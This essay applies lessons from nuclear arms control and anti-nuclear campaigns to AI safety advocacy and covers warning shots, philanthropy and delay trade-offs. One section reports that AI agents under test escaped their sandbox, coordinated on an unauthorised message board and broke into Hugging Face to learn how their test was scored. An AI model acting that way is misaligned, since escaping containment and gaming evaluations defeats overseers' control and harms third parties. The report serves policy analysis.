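If two countries in a race are equally careful, an accident makes winning and losing worse by the same amount, so each has as much reason to race as before. If each thinks the other is more reckless, as rivals often do, the accident gives both more reason to win.

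With the same numbers, the accident also makes an agreement more attractive. If the risks are equal and each country has an even chance of winning, each could expect 25 from racing before the accident, compared with zero if both stopped. After the accident, each could expect −55 from racing, so both would do better to stop. But a country that stopped alone would expect −100. A warning shot can therefore make a mutual halt better for both countries than racing, but someone still has to propose a halt that both can verify.

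### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*).

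Experts disagreed about what had gone wrong. In Stokel-Walker's *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the agent had not gone rogue, and that it did what OpenAI had asked but cheated. His view suggests a need for more secure tests. Sabin's *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (2026) reports that other researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. If they are right, companies may also have to limit which agents they build and run.

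OpenAI acted sooner than lawmakers did. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the company's new rules, which bind only OpenAI. Frontier training now has no live internet access, a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, and OpenAI reviews each model before staff use it and again before release.

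California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had noted that courts often end up overseeing a new technology when the rules for it are unclear, and gives the example of the prosecution of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program disrupted the early internet in 1988. A lawsuit can make carelessness expensive for one company, but it can't produce an agreement with China.

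No binding international response has followed. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

The break-in was highly visible, and OpenAI's admission left little doubt about who was responsible. But the break-in did no obvious harm to the public in any country, so few governments felt pressure to respond. AI also has no equivalent of the atomic energy agency to draft a treaty. The most prominent American proposal, the Sanders-Casar bill, went far beyond what this one incident could persuade a Republican Congress to pass. In September, President Trump was still describing superintelligence as a race to win.

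It is too early to call the incident a failed warning shot. Five months have passed since July, and the law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill took more than three times that long. Further incidents could also add to the effect of this one.

### Waiting for a warning shot

The case for relying on a warning shot is that governments rarely act on forecasts. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* argues that an incident lets campaigners ask officials to respond to "demonstrated failures", and that pauses or compulsory oversight may be open to discussion only after one occurs. Wilkinson and colleagues likewise think rapid international progress may have to wait for a crisis, because the United States and China both put national advantage first.

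An accident that prompts good policy may never come. Leicht suggests in *Against Wake-Up Calls* that AI's harms may become more likely without becoming more dramatic, so few would make national headlines. Mass unemployment would get attention, but by then the harm that policy was meant to prevent would have happened. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* adds that an incident must come early enough for governments to respond, and finds it quite plausible that no incident will produce an adequate response.

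Hoping for a disaster also looks bad. The Option Space quotes John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, as hoping that "something bad happens" and that AI is undeniably the cause. Opponents could easily use such remarks to discredit people who want to prevent harm.

Preparing for an incident makes much more sense than waiting for one. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving government AI institutes authority to act in a crisis, and setting up private channels between rival governments. Campaigners also need proposals suited to incidents of different severity. After the Hugging Face break-in, they could have asked legislators to make OpenAI's new rules on internet access and emergency shutdown compulsory for every frontier developer. OpenAI would have had a reason to agree, since the rules would then bind its competitors too. A more serious accident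 might justify a mutual halt by the United States and China, but only if their officials had already discussed how to verify it.

Campaigners should be ready to explain an accident. If people blame one careless company, its rivals can present themselves as the safe choice and speed up. Evidence that other companies' systems fail in similar ways would make that harder, so campaigners should press for laws that require developers to disclose near misses publicly. A report that reaches only officials may help them fix a fault, but the public would not hear about it, just as it did not hear about Petrov's false alarm in 1983.

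## What happened when foundations stopped funding nuclear arms control

Experts can have a proposal ready for a crisis only if someone pays them to work on it in quieter years. In nuclear arms control, much of that money came from a few American foundations. In February 2021 one of the two largest, the MacArthur Foundation, announced that it was winding down its nuclear programme.

### What the donors paid for

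Private donors supported arms control from early on. Cyrus Eaton, for example, paid for the first Pugwash meeting in 1957. By the 1980s foundations were helping to build institutions. MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* says the foundation gave Harvard's Belfer Center some of its first funding in 1984 and began supporting Stanford's security centre when that was "a tiny little program". The foundation also helped develop the Monterey Institute, which trained many young specialists.

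Other donors paid for campaigning. The sculptor Sally Lilienthal started Ploughshares in her San Francisco living room in 1981, according to Ploughshares' *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). Emma Belcher, who worked at MacArthur before moving to Ploughshares, said in the Wilson Center's *Interview with Emma Belcher* (2023) that MacArthur mostly funded academics whose research was relevant to policy, while Ploughshares backed activists, including ICAN. The law encouraged MacArthur's caution, because American private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. They can pay experts to brief members of Congress and their staff, as MacArthur did.

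### How much money there was

The Peace and Security Funding Map, a database of foundation grants, gives a rough measure of this funding. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, an online forecasting question, quotes these yearly totals from it.

| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for nuclear issues ($ million) | 45.9 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 49.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |

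The totals probably vary from year to year partly because a large grant covering several years can be counted in a single year, and the last figure may be incomplete. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022) used data from the same source and put the average at about $47 million a year. MacArthur gave about $15 million of that, or roughly a third, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York was the other very large donor. MacArthur estimated its own share to be higher, at around 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil society groups. The American government was spending more than a thousand times the field's total on its nuclear forces.

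### MacArthur's big bet

In about 2014 MacArthur's board decided that the foundation was working in too many areas and asked its staff to choose problems they might solve. The nuclear team chose highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials that make a bomb possible. It wanted countries to stop producing them and eliminate their stocks, through an international agreement negotiated by 2030. The timing looked good because President Obama had been pressing countries to give up such material.

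After Donald Trump's election in 2016, the staff persuaded the board to spend more on protecting existing treaties, but the original goal stayed the same. By June 2020, the foundation had made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organisations.

MacArthur had hired a consultancy, ORS Impact, to evaluate the programme. Its report, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), found that grantees had produced credible proposals, got them to officials and kept unofficial talks going between rival countries. They had also contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium fuel plant in South Carolina and American funding to study submarine reactors that would not need bomb-grade uranium. But talks on a global treaty had stalled, and the United States had left the INF Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran. The evaluators wrote that there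 was "not a clear line of sight" to a stable system of nuclear agreements by 2025 unless the political situation improved and MacArthur changed its strategy.

The MacArthur Foundation's board ended its nuclear programme. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* attributes the decision to the lack of a path to the programme's goals "within the Big Bet's timeframe". The foundation also says such programmes are time-limited by design, but its final evaluation acknowledges that this one closed earlier than planned.

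Belcher, who left during the review and took no part in the decision, thinks the evaluators judged the programme by a goal that events had made obsolete. "If your strategy is not viable, you change the strategy," she said. Her departure may have mattered too, because it left the nuclear programme without its main advocate inside the foundation while a new president was reviewing MacArthur's priorities. The evaluation gave the board a good reason to drop its plan for uranium and plutonium, but the evaluators had not assessed whether other nuclear work was worth funding.

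### The last grants

The MacArthur Foundation withdrew gradually, committing about $30 million in final grants between 2021 and 2023. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) covers nearly $26 million of this. About half went to ten established organisations as flexible support. The rest paid for bringing new people into the field, research that challenged deterrence theory, and work on the security risks of expanding nuclear power.

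Nearly half of the ten established organisations found at least some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work. The foundation had paid to bring new people into the field just as it was withdrawing the money that might have kept them there. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

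Ploughshares likewise reports that talented young activists have left and that important organisations have closed. Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain", but nobody seems to have counted the departures. She forecast a funding gap of only about $5 million a year, because she expected a new donor, Longview Philanthropy, to give around $10 million. Even a gap that small could accompany a brain drain, since an organisation that loses its core funding gains nothing if the new donor prefers to fund others.

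### What the exit did not cause

Philanthropic funding was falling before MacArthur announced its decision. The database shows a drop of $50 million between 2018 and 2020, more than three times what MacArthur gave in an average year. Onderco's *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2025) reports that the W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations had withdrawn much earlier, after concluding in the 1990s that grants had few chances to change policy. The Hewlett Foundation left later, citing a lack of measurable progress.

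The field was also driving away younger people before it lost funding, a problem more money would not have solved. Belcher described a 2019 report, based on more than 70 interviews, in which younger women and people of colour said Washington's nuclear organisations had treated them badly.

MacArthur did not cause the collapse of arms control either. The United States left the INF Treaty and the Iran deal while the foundation was still funding the field heavily, and those losses helped persuade it to stop. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, blame today's difficulties on the end of the American-Russian agreements, growing great-power rivalry, and a Chinese arsenal that may reach 1,500 warheads by 2035. An extra $15 million a year for American think tanks would probably not have changed any of these.

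The more plausible harm is to future negotiations. Government expertise has been shrinking too, and the Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained staff and professional relationships among the losses. In 2025 the association warned that federal layoffs and a planned reorganisation would weaken the government further, which made outside experts more important. If Washington, Moscow and Beijing decide to negotiate limits, fewer people inside or outside government will know how to draft and verify them.

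### The new donors

Carnegie is now the largest private donor. In April 2025 it organised a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor, which offered up to $10.2 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). The consortium received nearly 500 applications for the first round. It awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026).

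On the same day in January 2026, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) listed 20 awards, eight of them for consortium projects. Without the overlap, the two announcements total about $10.7 million. The grants include funding for Track II talks with Russia and half a million dollars for the American branch of Pugwash.

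This money only partly replaces MacArthur's. The consortium funds specific projects, such as war games and a study of how to detect nuclear weapons in orbit, whereas MacArthur's last grants to established organisations could pay for salaries and rent. None of the 12 projects is a public campaign. Belcher thinks the field's donors have long concentrated on expert advice and badly neglected movement building, so policymakers have little incentive to take the advice.

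### Was MacArthur right to leave?

The case for leaving is that a foundation should spend its money where it can do the most good. MacArthur spent more than $100 million, and its evaluators could point to useful reports and a few national decisions, but the treaties the programme was meant to protect were collapsing. They also noted that when governments are not interested, civil society can do little beyond giving advice and arranging talks. Onderco, who drew on more than 40 interviews with people in the field, was also doubtful. He leans towards "not really" on whether civil society has succeeded this century, if success means directly reducing the risk of nuclear use.

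Defenders of the funding reply that it is valuable because it prepares people to act when a rare opportunity arises. Their best example is from 1991, when Harvard researchers with Carnegie support warned that the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons might escape central control as the country broke up. Carnegie's president helped bring the researchers together with senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and within weeks Congress had authorised up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle the weapons. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis 2013) investigates Carnegie's role and describes the recollections of people involved as among the most helpful sources. Participants may overstate their own part, but the researchers clearly had a proposal ready when Congress needed one.

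A short evaluation can easily miss this kind of value. If a major opening has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in any year, a six-year review period would contain none about 74 per cent of the time, however well prepared the grantees were.

That argument could also be used to defend bad programmes, because a useless field would have the same lack of results. Donors could instead test readiness directly by asking whether grantees have a draft agreement that a government could use, whether officials take their calls, and whether anyone under 40 could do the work if the senior experts retired. MacArthur's grantees would have done well on the first two. MacArthur was probably right to give up its 2030 goal but wrong to leave altogether, because the field depended heavily on it and $15 million a year is little to spend on insurance against nuclear war.

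### Who pays for AI safety

AI safety also relies on a few very rich donors. The largest has long been Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another. If Moskovitz and Tuna stopped funding AI safety, many groups would lose their main funder, as some nuclear groups did when MacArthur's final grants ran out.

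Some AI safety donors own stakes in AI companies, which creates a problem that nuclear groups did not have to the same degree. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz invested too. Such donors have more to give when the companies boom, and would have less after a crash or a successful campaign to stop AI development. Critics can also ask whether they would fund a campaign against their own investments. There is some evidence that Tallinn would, since he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the call to ban superintelligence. Even so, a group that wants to oppose the companies is safer if it does not depend on their shareholders.

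As in the nuclear field, much less money has gone to public organising than to research and policy work. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes said that PauseAI had worked in more than 15 countries on under $600,000 since 2023, and warned that its money would run out in October 2026. By comparison, Carnegie's latest grant to Princeton, a single grant, was $800,000. PauseAI evidently survived, since it held its London rally in November, but a group that can't be sure of paying its staff in a few months will struggle to plan a campaign lasting years.

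Their argument for funding PauseAI resembles the defence of nuclear experts. A movement must already exist to use a sudden opening, and they think politicians already hear good briefings on AI policy but lack voters who care about it. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. This account comes from a fundraising appeal, and one politician's remark is weak evidence, but it fits Belcher's complaint about nuclear philanthropy.

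The Future of Life Institute has far more to spend than PauseAI, largely because of a very large cryptocurrency gift from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an American campaign for AI regulation that "could spend up to $8 million", according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). That maximum is more than 13 times what PauseAI had received in three years. The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, and its advertisements are about work and family rather than extinction. Starting outside the big coastal cities makes sense, as it did for the nuclear freeze. But the advertising will stop when the money runs out, so the campaign will have a more lasting effect if it also recruits local volunteers who carry on afterwards.

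AI safety groups could also face an evaluation like MacArthur's. A donor who funds work towards a treaty on superintelligence by 2030 may see no progress in 2028 and conclude the strategy has failed. Groups should agree with donors beforehand on what would count as readiness, and ask for at least two years' notice before a major grant ends.

If a large donor left AI safety, some people would suffer more than others. Technical researchers could often move to an AI company, though they would lose some independence. Campaigners for a pause have no such employer, so they have the most reason to build up reserves and small donations while their current backers are still funding them.

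## The movement against nuclear power and the charge against AI safety

Critics of AI safety usually cite the campaign against nuclear power stations rather than the test ban or the freeze. They say the campaign scared the public away from a clean technology and left people breathing coal smoke. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), a letter to his readers, the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that "overblown concerns about the safety of nuclear power plants" had stifled the industry, "leading to millions of premature deaths from air pollution". He fears that exaggerated worries about AI will likewise hurt people who would benefit from faster progress.

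Ng blames oil companies for the fear, while others blame the protesters. The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause …*, quote the environmental writer Mark Lynas, who said the movement "stopped dozens of half-built or proposed reactors".

The charge holds only if fear stopped utilities from building reactors or keeping them running, people died because of the lost electricity, and AI resembles nuclear power in the ways that matter.

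### How campaigners fought reactors

A nuclear power station uses the heat of controlled fission to make steam, which drives a generator. It can't explode like an atomic bomb, but if the cooling fails, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* suggests that nuclear power never fully lost its military associations, and the movements against reactors and weapons shared many members. Mobilization for Survival, an American coalition formed in 1977, opposed both. The German Greens, who later campaigned against the Pershing II, grew partly out of protests at reactor sites.

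One of the most successful protests took place at Wyhl, a village in south-western Germany. In February 1975 local farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the site of a planned reactor. Police removed them, but about 28,000 people returned days later, and protesters held the site for months. The utility never built the reactor. The Clamshell Alliance copied the occupation at Seabrook, New Hampshire, where police arrested 1,414 people in 1977. Seabrook's owners eventually finished one of the two planned reactors.

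Legal challenges probably delayed more American reactors than site occupations did. A utility needed one licence to build a reactor and another to run it. At each stage, opponents could join the hearings as "intervenors", question the utility's experts and then appeal to the courts. In 1971, opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a ruling that the Atomic Energy Commission had to examine each plant's environmental effects properly, which held up licensing across the country for more than a year.

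Campaigners also persuaded some states to stop new construction. A 1976 California law bars new reactors until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of their most dangerous waste, and the United States still has no permanent disposal site for it.

Activists had to learn some engineering to argue at hearings. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits the protesters at Seabrook and at Diablo Canyon in California with whatever strong safety culture the American industry had. The Nation is a left-wing magazine sympathetic to the protesters. But if its account is even partly right, critics can't treat the industry's good safety record as proof that the protesters had nothing to worry about.

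### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

On 28 March 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people living nearby received, on average, less radiation from the accident than they would normally get in two days. Even so, public opinion turned against nuclear power, and regulators approved no new reactors for more than 30 years.

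By the time of the accident, though, utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors. Koomey and Hultman report that the last order came in 1978 and that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. About 40 per cent of all American cancellations came before 1979.

Slower growth in demand explains much of this. American electricity use grew by about 7 per cent a year until the early 1970s, doubling every ten years. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 per cent a year, a rate at which doubling takes 23 years. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, with many plants still under construction.

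Interest rates then rose to nearly 20 per cent around 1980. If a lawsuit delayed an unfinished reactor by five years, a utility that had borrowed $1 billion to build it would owe $1.28 billion at 5 per cent interest, but about $2 billion at 15 per cent. Protest and high interest rates therefore made each other's effects worse, and nobody can neatly divide the blame between them.

In *The anti-nukes scuppered nuclear*, Devanney argues that rising costs had killed American nuclear power by the mid-1970s. He thinks the movement arrived too late to be responsible, since he dates the first protest against nuclear power itself to Wyhl in 1975. But thousands of people had already protested against a French reactor at Bugey in 1971, the year of the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Still, he is right that the large American protests came after reactor orders had collapsed.

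Poberejsky and Gex think the Three Mile Island accident mattered much more. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors mid-construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. They also built a statistical stand-in for the United States from other countries' records, and estimate that the country would have about 200 more reactors if the accident hadn't happened.

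The jump in abandoned projects is good evidence that the accident harmed the industry, although interest rates and spare capacity were also very high in those years. The estimate of 200 reactors is much less convincing, because it assumes that a building boom would have continued when orders for new reactors had already stopped.

Safety rules clearly raised costs, but so did poor management. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, found that 72 per cent of the increase in plant costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. A government database from the time listed new safety rules, constant redesign, rework and low morale as causes. Many utilities had also begun building with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

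Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. They attribute about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work. That figure does not apply to whole plants, because the direct cost of the building was only 3 or 4 per cent of the total. Bad planning also wasted a lot of working time. In one survey, workers at nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mainly because they lacked tools or materials or because crews got in each other's way.

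Protest probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, but utilities would have cancelled many of them anyway. At a few plants, opponents were decisive. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* reports that the Shoreham plant near New York had taken 12 years and $4.2 billion. Shoreham never entered commercial service, because the local and state governments refused to support an evacuation plan.

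### France, South Korea and Germany

France had large protests too. In 1977 a demonstrator died in clashes with police at Creys-Malville, where the government was building an experimental reactor. But a single state-owned utility was building a series of similar reactors, and opponents had fewer chances to stop construction in hearings or state legislatures. Nuclear power came to supply about 70 per cent of France's electricity.

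Eash-Gates and colleagues cite evidence that French costs fell when the same company built the same model repeatedly. Koomey and Hultman note that French costs still rose overall, even though France had no accident like Three Mile Island. South Korea has built reactors unusually quickly, and its main expansion began under military governments that protesters could not vote out. Independent figures for its reactor costs are scarce.

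The experience of these countries suggests that a movement can achieve much more where the government gives it legal openings and the industry is already struggling. It also suggests that American utilities could have built reactors more cheaply by agreeing on a few designs.

The charge fits Germany best. The Green Party entered government in 1998, and its coalition agreed to phase out nuclear power. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. About 250,000 Germans protested over the following weeks, and Merkel reversed her policy. Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors that year and the last three in 2023. High construction costs can't explain the closures, because the reactors were already built and cheap to run.

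### Did oil companies create the fear?

Some evidence supports Ng's claim about oil companies. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) describes how coal companies, miners' unions and railways lobbied together against support for nuclear power in the 1960s. In 1970 the head of the oil company Atlantic Richfield gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, which opposed reactors.

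Their main evidence comes from the years around the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. They compared how the same members of Congress voted as the donations they received from fossil fuel companies changed. Larger donations were associated with fewer votes for nuclear power only after the accident, especially on close votes. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began making more speeches against nuclear power, while those sponsored by other unions did not.

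This suggests that fossil fuel interests took advantage of fear the accident had caused, though donors may have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds.

### The cost in lives

Burning coal produces fine particles that damage the heart and lungs. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They multiplied the electricity from reactors by the death rates of the fuels that would probably have replaced it. Their figure measures the benefit of the reactors that countries built, so it can't by itself show how many deaths protests against nuclear power caused.

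WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005) reported that scientists had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation from the accident and expected up to 4,000 eventually. Some estimates for all of Europe are several times higher, but still far below the death toll from coal.

In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) used hourly records and machine learning to predict what each power plant would have produced if ten reactors had not closed between 2011 and 2017. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated the cost at $12 billion a year, over 70 per cent of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner reported this version's death toll in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*. The 2022 journal version reduced the estimated cost to between €3 billion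 and €8 billion a year, still more than the likely benefits.

The Japanese deaths had a different cause. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts and found that people used less electricity when it cost more, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, and more than 4,500 nationwide.

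They compare this with a projected 130 deaths from Fukushima's radiation. That leaves out the evacuation, which caused an estimated 1,232 deaths according to an earlier summary by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020). But the shutdown could not undo the accident, so the better comparison is with the accidents it might have prevented. Even if it had prevented a second Fukushima, it would have caused about three times as many deaths as it prevented. This comparison leaves out the suffering of more than 100,000 people who had to leave their homes. Japan also had good reason to close reactors briefly while inspectors checked their defences against tsunamis.

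Makarin and colleagues give by far the largest estimate. They found that after Chernobyl each country with nuclear power added 0.3 fewer reactors a year, which adds up to 389 fewer reactors across 34 countries and 38 years. They then used satellite data to estimate that a new plant saves about 816,000 years of life by reducing air pollution, and concluded that the slowdown had led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide.

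They warn readers not to take the figure literally, and it is probably much too high. The calculation multiplies a number of reactors by the benefit of a whole plant, but a plant often has several reactors. It also counts 173 American reactors as lost because of Chernobyl, although American utilities had placed no orders since 1973 that weren't later cancelled.

The charge is right that closing working reactors caused deaths in Germany and Japan. Ng's "millions" of deaths could be right for the whole world, but only if nuclear power would otherwise have kept expanding quickly, which is doubtful given its costs.

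### How well does the comparison fit AI?

AI safety advocates reply that the worst case for AI is far worse. Chernobyl may kill some thousands of people, whereas an AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone and leave nobody to correct the mistake. A mistaken delay is easier to reverse. *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again* (Isachenkov, 2026) reports that countries are already returning to nuclear power. But a long delay does lasting harm because builders lose their skills. By 2020 the estimated price of two new reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, had risen from $14 billion to $25 billion.

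The size of the worst case matters only if its probability is not negligible. Ng says he deeply disagrees with people who think AI could cause human extinction. Engineers can estimate the danger of a reactor from its design and from decades of operating records, but nobody has such records for superintelligence. Both critics who call the fear of AI overblown and campaigners who give a precise chance of extinction therefore have much weaker evidence than is available for nuclear power.

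Many AI safety advocates support nuclear power, which shows that they do not oppose technology in general. Their support for nuclear power is not evidence for or against their views on AI.

Their proposals also differ from a nuclear phase-out because most would restrict the training of more powerful models and let people keep using existing ones. Germany's mistake was to close working reactors, so a pause on training would avoid the best-documented harm, though it would still delay any benefits from better models. Some proposals go further. The Sanders-Casar bill defines superintelligence so broadly that it might cover existing models, and campaigns against data centres could make today's AI scarcer.

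Ng uses the nuclear comparison to support a White House proposal that would override state laws limiting AI development. The comparison is more relevant to a ban than to a disclosure law such as California's SB 53.

### When is a delay worth its cost?

A delay saves lives on balance if the reduction in the chance of a disaster, multiplied by the number of people the disaster would kill, is greater than the number of deaths the delay causes.

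Germany's phase-out fails this test badly. According to the 2020 estimate, it caused about 1,100 deaths a year. Makarin and colleagues cite a yearly chance of core damage of about 1 in 20,000 for American reactors of a similar generation, which is about 1 in 2,000 for ten reactors. If every such accident killed 4,000 people, closing the ten reactors would save about two lives a year. Even if accidents were ten times as likely and ten times as deadly, closing them would save only about 200 lives a year.

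Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that advanced AI would otherwise prevent a certain number of deaths each year. The table shows how much a delay would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe to save at least as many lives, in expectation, as it loses. The larger number of prevented deaths is half of the roughly 60 million that occur each year.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
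|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.06 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |
| 30 million | 0.4 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |

Suppose the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, roughly what Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has estimated, and delaying AI by a year for extra safety work would cut that chance by a hundredth, or 0.1 percentage points. That would justify the delay if AI would save 5 million lives a year, but not if it would save 30 million. People who also count future generations would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction in risk.

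The case for a delay depends on how much it would reduce the risk, and a delay may not reduce the risk at all, even if the risk is high. If developers spend the year stockpiling chips, or a less careful company takes the lead, the delay could make a catastrophe more likely. Campaigners therefore need to explain what people would do with the extra time. Under the table's assumptions, even a small reduction in the risk would justify a short delay, so a critic who accepts those assumptions would have to argue that a delay would achieve almost nothing.

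### Mistakes AI campaigners can avoid

The German phase-out went wrong largely because coal replaced much of the lost nuclear power. If Germany had closed its coal plants first, it would have avoided most of the resulting deaths. AI campaigners should likewise ask what would replace whatever they restrict. If the replacement would be a less careful developer abroad, that is another reason to seek a mutual pause.

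A ban on new technology can also keep older and more dangerous versions in use. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept ageing reactors running longer after Chernobyl and built few of the safer new ones. That is another reason for an AI pause to exempt work that makes existing models safer.

California's moratorium on new nuclear plants lasts until there is a federal waste site, which the government has failed to provide for half a century. Campaigners who want a temporary pause on AI should set conditions that developers could meet, such as passing named tests, and say who decides whether they have been met. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence is safe, which a few determined sceptics could withhold for ever. Campaigners who want a permanent ban should say so openly instead of setting conditions they don't expect anyone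 to meet.

Rule changes during construction were especially expensive for reactor builders, who had to redo finished work. An AI regulator could set its requirements before a training run begins and change them during the run only if it finds a serious new danger.

Ng also complains that organisations survey the public to find messages that turn people against AI. He cites a large British study that found warnings of extinction largely failed, while concerns about warfare and the environment worked better. Testing messages is normal in politics, and a campaigner can sincerely worry about both jobs and extinction. But campaigners who exaggerate the water use of data centres because the issue polls well deserve Ng's criticism, and people may doubt their warnings about extinction too.

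Finally, AI safety groups should be careful about whose money they accept. The oil executive's gift to Friends of the Earth still helps critics portray opposition to nuclear power as a front for the nuclear industry's rivals. An AI safety group that took money from one AI company to campaign for rules that mainly hurt another would give its critics the same argument.

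## Where nuclear weapons and frontier AI differ

A small research field compares AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI policy. They cover four problems: how governments first try to control a new technology, how rival powers manage competition over it, which international institutions and agreements might work, and how a country can regulate safety at home. None of these is about running a campaign, so the field gives campaigners more guidance on which policies to demand than on how to get them adopted.

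Many of these works acknowledge the same weaknesses in the comparison. AI is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes much faster than nuclear technology did. Experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether anyone was obeying a treaty. There is also only one nuclear history, so nobody can test what else might have happened.

Hatz still thinks the analogy is useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, makes proposals as radical as the Baruch Plan easier to discuss, and can warn them when a nuclear policy would fail for AI because the technologies differ. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't help a campaigner who cites the 1963 test ban as evidence that governments could halt AI. That argument works only if AI resembles nuclear testing in the ways that made the ban possible.

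People who want to develop AI faster also use the nuclear analogy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that a 2024 report to Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and that the US energy secretary called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks such comparisons are misdirecting policy when the government needs time to deal with the dangers.

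She does find the comparison helpful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions. But she quotes two experts who wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful tool that anyone can use and improve.

### Danger without a Hiroshima

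The bomb had already destroyed two cities by the time scientists could campaign publicly against it, so nobody could say the danger was imaginary. AI campaigners are warning about a catastrophe that has not happened, and serious researchers such as Andrew Ng doubt that it will. That makes AI much harder to stigmatise.

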